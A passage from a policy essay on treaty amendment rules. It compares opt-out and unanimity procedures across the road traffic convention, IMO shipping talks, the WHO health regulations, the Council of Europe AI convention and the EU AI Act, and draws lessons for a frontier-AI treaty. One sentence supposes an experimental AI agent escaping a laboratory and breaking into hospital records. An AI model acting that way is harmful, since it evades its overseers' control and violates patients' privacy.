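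Ten of the fourteen objections arrived in the last week, and none in the first ten months. Governments also object late under other treaties. Reuters' *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reported that the United States sent its rejection of the 2024 changes to the International Health Regulations on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline.

Late replies weaken one of the procedure's safeguards. The Secretary-General informs every party of each reply, so a small ministry without its own experts could in principle copy better-staffed governments, but in practice it sees their answers too late. The notice of the Dutch acceptance of Article 34 bis went out on 14 January 2022, the day the window closed. In 1993, four governments objected within five days of each other to the rule on joining motorways, and another government that shared their worry would hardly have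 had time to object too.

### What governments do with the twelve months

The Dutch constitution requires parliament to approve an amendment before the country can be bound by it. Under Article 49, however, silence would bind the Netherlands anyway, so the government has to get parliament's approval in time or object.

The Netherlands only just finished approving Article 34 bis in time. The Tractatenblad printed the text on 20 April 2021, but the government did not ask its legal advisory council for an opinion until 5 November. The council replied twelve days later that it had no comments (Raad van State, 2021). On 25 November the foreign minister sent the amendment to parliament for silent approval, and members had until 25 December to ask for a vote (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Wijziging van artikel 1 en nieuw artikel 34bis*, 2021). Approval followed on 26 December, and the acceptance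 reached the Secretary-General on 13 January 2022.

Parliament therefore had one of the twelve months to ask for a vote. If thirty members had asked for one on Christmas Eve, the government would have had three weeks to get a bill through both chambers, and would almost certainly have had to reject the amendment and opt in later. For Italy's package, the Dutch government (2024) sent parliament the text on 29 May 2024, more than nine months into the window, and gave members until 5 July.

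Britain also counts parliamentary silence as approval. Under a 2010 act, the government may ratify a treaty unless the House of Commons votes against it within 21 sitting days, according to the UK Parliament's *Considered by the International Agreements Committee (IAC)*. If the House of Lords votes against it, the government can still ratify after a minister makes a statement. Parliament's timeline shows that ministers presented Article 34 bis on 12 October 2021, almost nine months after the Secretary-General circulated it, and that the scrutiny period ended on 22 November.

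The House of Lords International Agreements Committee considered the amendment at one meeting, together with an agreement on returning prisoners to Albania. Its report, *Scrutiny of international agreements* (2021), has six short paragraphs on the amendment. The committee asked the government nothing about it, but wanted more information on three points about the Albanian agreement. This was a sensible use of its time if ministers were right that Article 34 bis merely confirmed existing British practice. But the Department for Transport also said that Britain needed no new law to comply, so members would not get a bill on which to debate the article, although ministers were planning wider legislation on automated vehicles.

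Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the International Agreements Committee, told the Lords in March 2026 that 21 days is far too little time to scrutinise the minority of treaties that matter. Lord German added that the parliaments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland cannot respond in that time. The government can also choose a process that keeps an amendment from Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)* (2026). Ministers have traditionally said that they need flexibility to make agreements, and that Parliament can examine the laws that put a treaty into effect. Goldsmith replied that the policy is already fixed by then. Under the 2010 act, Parliament has voted against a treaty only once, when the Lords opposed an asylum agreement with Rwanda, according to PoliticsHome.

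MPs raised the same concern about the health regulations in December 2023, when they debated whether the Commons should vote on changes to them. The minister replied that the government's approach to the negotiations did not compromise British sovereignty (Parallel Parliament's *International Health Regulations 2005* (2023)). A later government accepted all the 2024 changes after officials had reviewed them, according to the UK Parliament.

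These cases partly answer the objection that treating silence as consent bypasses parliaments. Article 49 leaves a year for a vote, but the British and Dutch governments used up most of it before presenting the text. Countries can handle this differently. Australia, for example, refers government decisions to amend a treaty to a parliamentary committee, which takes public submissions and holds hearings on major decisions, according to the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *JSCOT Committee Statement on WHO Related Treaty Actions*.

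Finland has made the most use of the twelve months. In May 2021 its transport ministry asked more than sixty bodies about Article 34 bis, including the police, the data protection ombudsman, trade unions, universities and a driverless-vehicle company. The ministry was already inclined to accept the amendment, according to Kommunikationsministeriet's *Förslag av FN:s generalsekreterare för att ändra artikel 1 och 34 (bis)* (2021). It thought a government decree would be enough to implement it, because the article would change little until Finland wrote its own detailed rules. The president approved the amendment on 5 November, according to Finlands författningssamling's *Statsrådets förordning om ändringar i konventionen om vägtrafik* (2022), and Finland replied thirteen days later.

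Refusing part of a package takes longer, even when nobody at home disagrees. Finland did not want to allow a clause in Italy's package on red warning lamps for emergency vehicles. In January 2024 the foreign ministry advised that excluding the clause needed Parliament's approval and then a decision by the president, and that Finland had to state the exclusion when it accepted the rest (Ulkoministeriö (2024)). The transport ministry had opened a consultation on 20 December 2023. Liikenne- ja viestintäministeriö's *Lausuntoyhteenveto* (2024) lists fourteen replies, none of them against the package or the exclusion, though the road safety body Liikenneturva criticised one change, which ended the requirement for rear lamps to be on together with daytime lamps. Parliament then approved both the package and the exclusion (Riksdagen's *Lag om ändringar i konventionen om vägtrafik*). Finland sent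 its reply to the Secretary-General on 22 July 2024, seven months after the consultation began.

### What a shorter window would cost

Governments may reply late because they need the whole year, or because they work to whatever deadline they have. The Dutch dates suggest that the deadline explains much of the delay. The steps that Dutch law required for Article 34 bis took 51 days, from the request for legal advice to parliament's approval, and the government could have started them in the spring. A six-month window would probably have been enough for a simple acceptance.

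Six months would not have been enough for Finland to exclude the lamp clause. That took seven months, not counting the time the ministry spent drafting the bill. Finland would have had to shorten the consultation, accept a rule it didn't want, or reject the whole package and sort out the details afterwards.

With too little time to decide, more governments would probably object as a precaution, because a government can withdraw an objection later but cannot object after the deadline. The Netherlands objected as a precaution in 2025 over the new road signs. The constitutions of 148 countries require parliament to approve at least some treaties, according to evidence to the Lords committee reported by PoliticsHome, though not all of these countries would need approval for a technical change. Each precautionary objection counts towards the blocking threshold, so a window that is too short could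 stop an amendment that no government opposes.

Shorter objection windows work elsewhere partly because governments review the text beforehand. Parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations have six months to object, but they can send technical experts to the committee that votes on the text. Drafters of an AI treaty would be under pressure to choose a short window, and governments would need a similar chance to review amendments beforehand.

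### What the other parties' silence shows

Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Russia, Sweden and Switzerland formally proposed Article 34 bis. Of these, only Switzerland also accepted it in writing. The other six stayed silent, although they clearly supported their own proposal. Germany, which had abstained when WP.1 adopted the text, also stayed silent. Silence can therefore mean that a government supports an amendment, or that its doubts are too minor for it to object formally.

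Silence can also mean that nobody looked. Every reply on the status page came from a European government, and eight governments sent all fourteen, with Finland sending five. We can't tell from the record how many of the others studied a proposal and were content with it. Failing to look hardly mattered for Article 34 bis, because a party that disliked driverless cars could still ban them. The silence is therefore poor evidence that eighty governments would have accepted a new duty. It is also poor evidence that they were neglecting their work, since too few governments replied even when the 1949 convention required them to.

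Small administrations complain that a foreign ministry with a handful of lawyers can't examine every notice from every depositary. Defenders of opt-out amendments reply that a ratification rule would leave the same ministry with outdated rules, which may serve it worse, and that it has agreed to rely on others to do the drafting. This is reasonable as long as the drafters know what the absent states need. The Dutch government's *Wijziging van artikel 1 en nieuw artikel 34bis*, a note to parliament, describes all the parties as having a seat in WP.1, but a seat helps only governments that send someone to Geneva. Car makers, suppliers and interest groups also take part, without a formal vote.

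### American doubts about rules made abroad

The United States Constitution lets the president make treaties only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. An opt-out amendment binds the country without this vote if the government doesn't object. American lawyers who worry about this often cite *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

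The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned it in developed countries from 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 metric tons for such uses in the United States. They allowed 7,659 tons of that to come from new production, and said each country should take its existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed the full 7,659 tons without deducting further stocks. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions.

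The court held that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act, and that federal courts could not enforce them. Judge Randolph wrote that otherwise, either Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body, or the parties could amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's approval. He argued that if the United States had a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, nobody would think they had changed American law. He read the decisions as political commitments that governments enforce through negotiation.

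International lawyers quickly saw that the reasoning could reach beyond pesticides. Within a week, Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a post on an international law blog, rated the ruling's implications above those of a case that colleagues had chosen as the most important of the month. But the holding is narrow. The parties had reached these decisions by consensus, not by tacit acceptance, under a clause that left the details of the exemption open. The court read the statute in a way that avoided the constitutional question, and Judge Edwards wrote separately to stress how limited the holding was.

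The court also did not rule on the protocol's "adjustments", which bind every party without ratification. Both sides agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments, and Congress had included adjustments when it defined the protocol in the Clean Air Act. Congress may therefore be able to avoid the difficulty by accepting future changes in advance by statute. It can also refuse to, as when it told the EPA, after the parties agreed the methyl bromide ban in 1997, to follow a timetable no stricter than the one in effect on 21 October 1998.

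Supporters of tacit acceptance can argue that when the Senate approves a treaty with a tacit acceptance clause, it also consents to later amendments. The 2006 ruling leaves this question open. Even if the argument succeeds, an amendment might bind the United States towards other governments without creating any new duty for American companies until Congress or an agency acts.

### What makes the chance real

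The road traffic record suggests five conditions for a real chance to object, and the convention meets some of them better than others.

- Notice has to reach the officials who would apply the rule, with an explanation, and preferably while the wording can still change. Every party receives the text and a memorandum. But WP.1 adopted Article 34 bis in September 2020, so governments in the room had nearly sixteen months to consider the final wording and a say in it beforehand.
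- Time has to cover the slowest lawful route to a refusal, and not just the route to an acceptance. Finland needed at least seven months, and the Dutch government expected to need more than twelve for the new road signs.
- Expertise is the condition that a treaty text can do least to supply. Finland could consult sixty organisations about driverless cars. Few governments could find sixty that understand a safety test for frontier AI, so many would need shared advisers or an early opinion from a government they trust.
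- Refusal has to cost little. Article 49 does well here, since an objector stays in the treaty and in practice may reject a single clause. Pressure from a powerful state could still make a refusal expensive.
- A way back has to exist for governments that choose wrongly. Article 49 gives one only to objectors. A government that overlooked the notice in 2021 is as firmly bound by Article 34 bis as Switzerland, which proposed the article and accepted it in writing.

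## What happens when powerful states oppose a change?

None of the largest powers has fought an amendment to the road traffic convention. The refusals of 1993 mostly concerned national habits, such as merging in turn. We can therefore learn little from the convention about what happens when a state that can put pressure on others opposes a change.

In 2025 the United States opposed two changes designed to take effect unless states objected, one at the shipping agency IMO and one at the World Health Organization. Opponents stopped the IMO change before the objection stage. Governments had already adopted the health rules, so the United States opted out and the rules took effect without it.

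### A carbon price for shipping

In April 2025 IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a draft amendment to Annex VI of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships. Annex VI covers air pollution, and the amendment is called the Net-Zero Framework. It would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce more than 85% of shipping's emissions. Each year their fuel would have to release less greenhouse gas per unit of energy. A ship that missed its limit would have to use surplus credits, saved from earlier years or transferred from cleaner ships, or pay into a new fund. According to IMO, the fund would reward ships that use near-zero fuels and help poorer countries with the costs.

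The vote was 63 to 16, with about two dozen states abstaining and the United States taking no part. Brazil, China, India, Japan and the EU voted in favour, and Saudi Arabia, Russia, Venezuela and the United Arab Emirates voted against, according to Riviera's *The great compromise*, a trade press report. Abstentions do not count, so support was about 80%, well above the two-thirds that adoption requires. But many states with strong views had abstained, and BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, called the support "less than impressive".

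The committee planned to adopt the text at an extraordinary session in October. After a ten-month objection window and a six-month wait, it would have entered into force on 1 March 2027.

The public American campaign began in August, when four cabinet secretaries denounced the framework as a global carbon tax in the US Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. On 10 October, four days before the session, officials said they were considering retaliation against countries that supported the plan (Shakil and Baertlein 2025, Reuters). The measures under consideration included sanctions on individual officials, extra port fees, visa restrictions on ships' crews and a ban on vessels from some countries, according to The Maritime Executive's *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*.

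### Why the acceptance rule mattered

On the second day of the session, the United States asked the committee to require explicit rather than tacit acceptance of this amendment. MARPOL allows both. Annex VI has 108 parties, so the two rules would have worked as follows.

| | Tacit acceptance | Explicit acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for entry into force | Fewer than 36 objections, from parties with less than half of world tonnage | Written acceptance by 72 parties with at least half of world tonnage |
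| Effect of a party's silence | Helps the amendment pass | Holds the amendment up |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | 16 months | No limit |

To block the change under tacit acceptance, opponents without half the world's tonnage would have needed 36 governments to object in writing. Explicit acceptance would have let them block it if 37 governments did nothing, and a similar rule had stalled the amendments to IMO's 1960 ship safety convention.

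The choice of acceptance procedure also affected how exposed the framework's supporters would be to American retaliation. Once the committee had adopted the text, a government that feared it could have let the text take effect by not objecting. Explicit acceptance would have required 72 governments to send a letter that Washington could see and punish them for.

A third difference was that the amendment set fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring due to start on 1 January 2028. Under explicit acceptance, those dates could have passed before the amendment entered into force. BIMCO warned that some requirements might then have applied retroactively.

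According to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*, the United States argued that a slower procedure suited such a divisive measure, and accused the framework's supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. The first argument has some force, because IMO usually uses tacit acceptance for technical adjustments, whereas this amendment would have created a fund to collect large sums from shipowners. Several governments had doubted that MARPOL covered such a measure, although IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could decide it did.

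Murray (2025), in *Avoiding Another Kyoto*, explained that governments also chose to amend MARPOL partly because a US Secretary of State should be able to accept an amendment without Congress. Murray concluded that this would not be enough. Still, a critic in Washington could fairly say that the procedure was attractive because it avoided a vote in Congress.

Supporters replied that IMO had used tacit acceptance for over fifty years and that nobody had questioned it for this text until that Wednesday. Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and the World Shipping Council, a group of shipping lines, expected delays of years or even decades. China had supported the framework the day before but now seemed to favour explicit acceptance. The chair, Harry Conway of Liberia, found that a majority wanted to keep the usual rule and sent the question to a drafting group.

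Tacit acceptance would not have guaranteed success either. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register 46.5% of the world's deadweight tonnage, according to *Ambition won't be enough* (2026), an article in the marine fuel publication ENGINE. MARPOL uses gross tonnage instead, but the three would probably need only a few allies to block an amendment after adoption. The United States could not have blocked one by objecting alone, because its registered fleet is small.

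### Adjourned before the clock started

The drafting group produced a text with both acceptance options, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. The committee never chose between them. On Friday 17 October, when a vote on the acceptance rule was near, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

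Adjournment needed only a simple majority, while adoption needed two-thirds. If four of the 57 states that voted to adjourn had voted the other way, the motion would have failed. At least 19 of the 127 states that took part could not have voted on adoption because they were not parties to Annex VI, so states with no duties under the annex may have helped to postpone a change to it.

The framework could have failed even without the adjournment. Opponents needed just over a third of the votes to defeat it, and states that publicly supported a delay may have been ready to vote no. The adjournment spared supporters that risk and left the approved draft pending.

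Fifteen states that had supported the framework in April voted for the delay, including China, India, Panama and Türkiye. Ten more, including Greece, Japan and South Korea, moved from support to abstention. Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025), a law firm's summary, says support weakened "amid U.S. threats". The timing is consistent with U.S. pressure, and CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), a report from an engine industry association, describes unprecedented lobbying. But some of these states also had commercial reasons to hesitate. IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, rejected the suggestion that outside pressure had harmed the organisation, according to Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* (2025).

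The objection window under MARPOL opens only when the committee adopts an amendment. No window opened in October 2025, so no government had to object or opt out.

Article 49 of the road traffic convention does not require a vote before the objection period opens. A powerful state that opposed an amendment would have to persuade thirty other governments to object, and could not block it by getting a meeting adjourned. It could still delay the amendment for a long time in WP.1, where governments agree on the text beforehand.

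The adjournment also delayed changes that almost nobody opposed. The same package included stricter air pollution limits for the Northeast Atlantic, which the committee adopted about six months later, at its spring session, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026).

### The second deferral

The committee had reserved 4 December 2026 to resume the extraordinary session and vote. A working group met the week before and failed to agree on a text. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), several delegations argued at that meeting that Annex VI could not cover any scheme with compulsory payments. On 30 November the committee gave the reserved day to its regular session instead.

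That session ended on 4 December with a three-page outline and no legal text. The committee will meet for one day on 8 April 2027 and again in October, when the extraordinary session may resume, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US Federal Maritime Commission had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that backed the framework.

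Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that Dominguez said forcing a decision that undermined unity could make later work on guidelines and certification harder. Under the new outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and ships would first have to comply in 2030. The expected start has slipped by about two years in the twenty months since the draft was approved.

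The outline is also weaker than the framework, which had two sets of yearly limits with different charges for missing each. The outline starts with a single set that would split in two later, but gives no date for the split and no new targets, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The outline also adds an option, based on an idea from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq, for companies to invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Companies might earn a return on those investments, so a shipowner could profit even if its ship missed its target.

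Most countries still supported the two-tier limits and the fund, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). An opt-out would have let the opponents stay outside that stronger rule. Instead, they blocked its adoption and got a weaker draft for everyone. The committee has not yet decided which acceptance rule will apply to that draft.

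Meanwhile, governments are making their own carbon rules for shipping. The EU's emissions trading system has covered shipping since 2024, Britain planned to extend its own scheme to ships in July 2026, and Djibouti and Gabon charge ships that call at their ports, according to UNU-CRIS's *The IMO Net Zero Framework and the Challenges of Fragmentation*. Shipping companies could therefore face different rules in different ports even though no country has opted out of the IMO framework.

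### The health regulations

Once the World Health Assembly adopts an amendment to the International Health Regulations, opponents cannot block it, but they can refuse it for themselves. Until recently, governments had 18 months to refuse, and amendments took effect after 24 months. In May 2022, after a group of governments led by the United States sought a faster process, the Assembly agreed to cut these periods to 10 and 12 months.

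That change had to go through the old, slower procedure and took effect on 31 May 2024. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected it and kept the longer periods, so the regulations had two timetables for the next amendment.

On 1 June 2024 the Assembly adopted the next package of amendments by consensus, creating a new level of alert called a "pandemic emergency". The notice to governments went out on 19 September 2024. Most states had until 19 July 2025 to refuse the package, which took effect two months later. The four states on the old timetable had until March 2026, and the package was due to bind them in September 2026 if they did not refuse.

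The Biden administration had joined the consensus on the amendments. The Trump administration, which took office in January 2025 during the opt-out window, gave notice that the United States would leave the World Health Organization and rejected the amendments on 18 July. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, called the amendments' wording vague and broad and said they would have bound the country even after it left the organisation. Italy also rejected the amendments that month.

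A six-month window would have closed in March 2025, two months after the new administration took office, leaving it little time to review its predecessor's commitments.

The United States tried to prevent the shipping rule from binding other states, but it did not prevent the health amendments from doing so. One reason is that the Assembly had adopted the health amendments before the US administration changed. Another is that refusing them protected the United States more fully than refusing the shipping rule would have. The health regulations mainly oblige a government to act within its own country, so refusing a new duty largely removes it. A shipping charge would have affected American trade carried on foreign ships, and other countries can inspect any ship that enters their ports. A state has more reason to fight a rule's adoption if opting out will not spare it the effects.

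### Powerful states and vetoes

The survey of 691 environmental treaties gives broader evidence of what powerful states want from amendment rules. Treaties whose members differed more in economic size were more likely to leave future changes to fresh negotiation. On the researchers' scale of this inequality, the median score was 0.30 for treaties without amendment rules and 0.23 for treaties with them.

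When unequal groups did write amendment rules, they more often gave every party a veto. A quarter of the procedures that required everyone's consent came from treaties with inequality scores above 0.51. For each of the other types, the cutoff for the top quarter was 0.30 or lower. The researchers suggest that a dominant state already has an advantage in ordinary negotiations, so it has little reason to accept a procedure that lets others change the treaty without it.

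The United States and Russia fit this pattern. Treaties to which either belongs are more likely to require everyone's consent and less likely to let a majority bind everyone. China's treaties, like those of Mexico, Peru and Senegal, tend to let a majority adopt changes while giving members a right to stay out. But China has joined only 90 of the treaties, compared with an average of 174 for the other countries studied, and it favours large ones, which tend not to give members a veto. The pattern may therefore reflect which treaties China joins more than which rules it prefers. At the IMO in October 2025, China appeared to lean towards explicit acceptance.

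These correlations are hard to interpret because treaties that require everyone's consent also tend to have few parties. The survey also can't show how a state will behave when it strongly dislikes a particular amendment. Saudi Arabia and the United States belonged to a treaty with tacit acceptance, but tried to change that rule when the stakes rose.

### What two refusals can cost

How much an opt-out weakens an amendment depends on how one counts. The survey suggests counting pairs of states. A treaty among six states creates fifteen pairs. If one state refuses an amendment, the five pairs that include it stay under the old rule. If two refuse, nine of the fifteen pairs do.

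In a larger treaty, a few refusals matter much less by this measure. With N parties and k refusals, the share of pairs under the new rule is:

(N − k)(N − k − 1) / N(N − 1)

The road traffic convention has 91 parties, which form 4,095 pairs. If two parties opt out of an amendment, 3,916 pairs, or about 96%, still share the new rule. If thirty opt out, the most Article 49 allows before an amendment fails, the figure drops to 45%.

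Counting the pairs of countries that share a rule is a sensible measure for road traffic, where the treaty mainly governs how one country treats another's drivers and cars, but a poor one for rules whose effect depends on a few states. If Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands opted out of a MARPOL amendment, about 94% of pairs would still share the new rule, but nearly half of the world's shipping capacity would be registered in states that had rejected it. Inspections in foreign ports could partly make up for this.

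A safety standard for frontier AI would be an extreme case, because a few companies develop the most capable models and the states where they work have the most direct control over them. Suppose 91 states joined an AI treaty, with 60% of frontier development in one, 30% in a second and 10% spread among a few others. In this invented example, 89 of the 91 states would together host only 10% of frontier development.

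| States that opt out | Pairs under the new rule | Frontier development under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two with no frontier developers | 96% | 100% |
| Thirty with no frontier developers | 45% | 100% |
| Only the state with 60% | 98% | 40% |
| The states with 60% and 30% | 96% | 10% |

Under a procedure like Article 49, if only the two main states hosting frontier developers refused an amendment, it would still enter into force on time and bind 89 of the 91 parties. Nearly all pairs of parties would still share the same rules, but the standard would not cover nine-tenths of the AI work it was written to govern. If thirty states without frontier developers refused instead, far fewer pairs would share the same rules, but every leading company would still be covered.

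## What binding AI safety rules exist, and who can change them now?

As of December 2026, no treaty on frontier AI is in force, and the binding rules on AI safety are European Union or national law. The one general treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, has not taken effect.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The EU and eleven governments from outside the Council, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the talks on its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. China did not take part, and could join only after the convention takes effect and if every party agreed to invite it.

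The Council of Europe's (2024) treaty text has seven short articles of principles, on matters such as transparency, privacy and reliability. Article 16, which comes closest to a safety standard, requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. The article sets no particular test or pass mark, and it does not single out the most capable models.

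Because of its exemptions, the convention would not cover most training runs and internal tests of frontier AI. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and national defence falls outside it altogether. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably apply, for example, if an experimental agent escaped from a laboratory and broke into a hospital's records.

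Each party also chooses how to meet its obligation to address the risks that private companies create. It may apply the convention's obligations to them or take other measures. Norway will apply the obligations, Ukraine will take other measures and the EU will rely on its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

In October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention was not yet in force, although some websites describe it as such. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three more ratifications must come from states that are. The convention then takes effect on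 the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four states had ratified the day after the October list, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

### An amendment rule that needs everyone

Article 28 of the AI convention requires every party to accept an amendment in writing, whereas Article 49 of the road traffic convention counts silence as acceptance. A party, the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers (the Council of Europe's decision-making body) may propose an amendment to the AI convention, and the Committee of Ministers decides whether to approve it. The parties then have no deadline for accepting it, and it takes effect on the thirtieth day after the last acceptance.

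A single government that never replies can therefore block an amendment for all the others. Under such a rule, Belgium's one-sentence change to the road traffic convention would still not be in force.

According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters meant Article 28 mainly for minor procedural and technical changes and expected governments to make major ones through protocols. They required every party to accept an amendment so that all would take part equally and the text would develop uniformly. This prevents fragmentation, but even small corrections must go through one of the hardest amendment procedures a treaty can have. The preamble allows for further instruments on specific issues, so governments could still write a protocol on frontier AI with an easier procedure for amending its annexes.

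The parties have one quicker tool. Their conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, for example by explaining what testing "where appropriate" means for a new kind of system. These recommendations are not binding, but the drafters expected parties to take them into account in good faith.

The text sets out principles rather than technical standards for several reasons. The Committee of Ministers instructed the drafters to write general common principles. The drafters worked within the mandate of a human rights organisation and did not aim to regulate AI technology as such. They also wanted governments with different legal systems to be able to use their existing laws. Finally, they wanted the text to last, so they covered the whole life of an AI system without listing its stages and chose a definition of AI abstract enough to still apply as the technology changes.

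Leaving out technical detail was sensible under the current Article 28, because a test written into the convention in 2024 could be useless by now, and any one party could block its removal. But developers cannot learn from Article 16 which tests to run, and two governments can apply it very differently without either breaking it.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without ratification. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that Article 2 also covers developers outside the EU that place general-purpose models on its market. The Act therefore applies to American and Chinese companies whose governments have not agreed to it. A company can avoid these rules by keeping a model off the EU market.

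The strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

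The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a measure that EU lawmakers let it adopt on its own to update the less essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member governments sit, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three months. If neither objects, the new figure becomes law, so Article 97 treats silence as consent, much as the road traffic convention does.

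However, blocking a delegated act is harder than blocking a road traffic amendment, which takes only a third of the parties. It takes either a majority of all members of Parliament (361 of 720) or 20 of the 27 governments in the Council, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Governments also have no opt-out, so if 19 objected to a new threshold and Parliament did nothing, it would still bind all 27.

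As a stronger safeguard, either Parliament or the Council can take the power away from the Commission at any time. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal.

### What changed in 2026

The main text of the AI Act changes only through ordinary legislation, which needs majorities in both Parliament and the Council. The first amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, took about eight months. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026). Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. This was faster than an amendment under Article 49 of the Convention on Road Traffic,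 where the fixed periods alone total eighteen months.

The amendment partly loosened the law. An unofficial guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, lists eleven changes, including two new bans that applied from 2 December 2026. One covers systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and the other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained powers, including the power to impose daily penalty payments. But the amendment also delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment by sixteen months and those for AI in regulated products by twelve months, which shows that a quick procedure can postpone duties as easily as tighten them. The guide lists no change to the compute threshold.

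Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards behind them were late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. As with the driverless car rules, drafting caused the delay, and a quicker way to approve texts could not have shortened it.

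The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. Developers can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the AI Office can have the code revised without a vote in Parliament or the Council. The code is therefore the easiest part of the European system to update, but following it does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a formal standard would.

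Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the start (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In November, civil society groups and researchers complained in an open letter that the heaviest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute (reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Revising a threshold would not help much if nobody could tell which models exceeded it.

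### American decisions without legislation

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, and the executive makes the main decisions about frontier models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of one of its own models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

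No treaty procedure could match the nineteen days between withdrawal and return. The government did not have to circulate a proposal, wait for objections or ask Congress. But a rule that officials can change this fast is hard for anyone else to rely on. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information on the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other governments can't object to terms they have not seen, and a later president could drop the arrangement.

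Some American rules are harder to change. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure. Only the legislature can change that definition, but a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027.

| Rule | Who can change it | What one unwilling government can do | Time for a change |
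|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, once in force | Committee of Ministers, then every party | Block it by not replying | No limit |
| AI Act, main text | Parliament and Council, by majority | Vote against it, but is bound if outvoted | About 8 months in 2026 |
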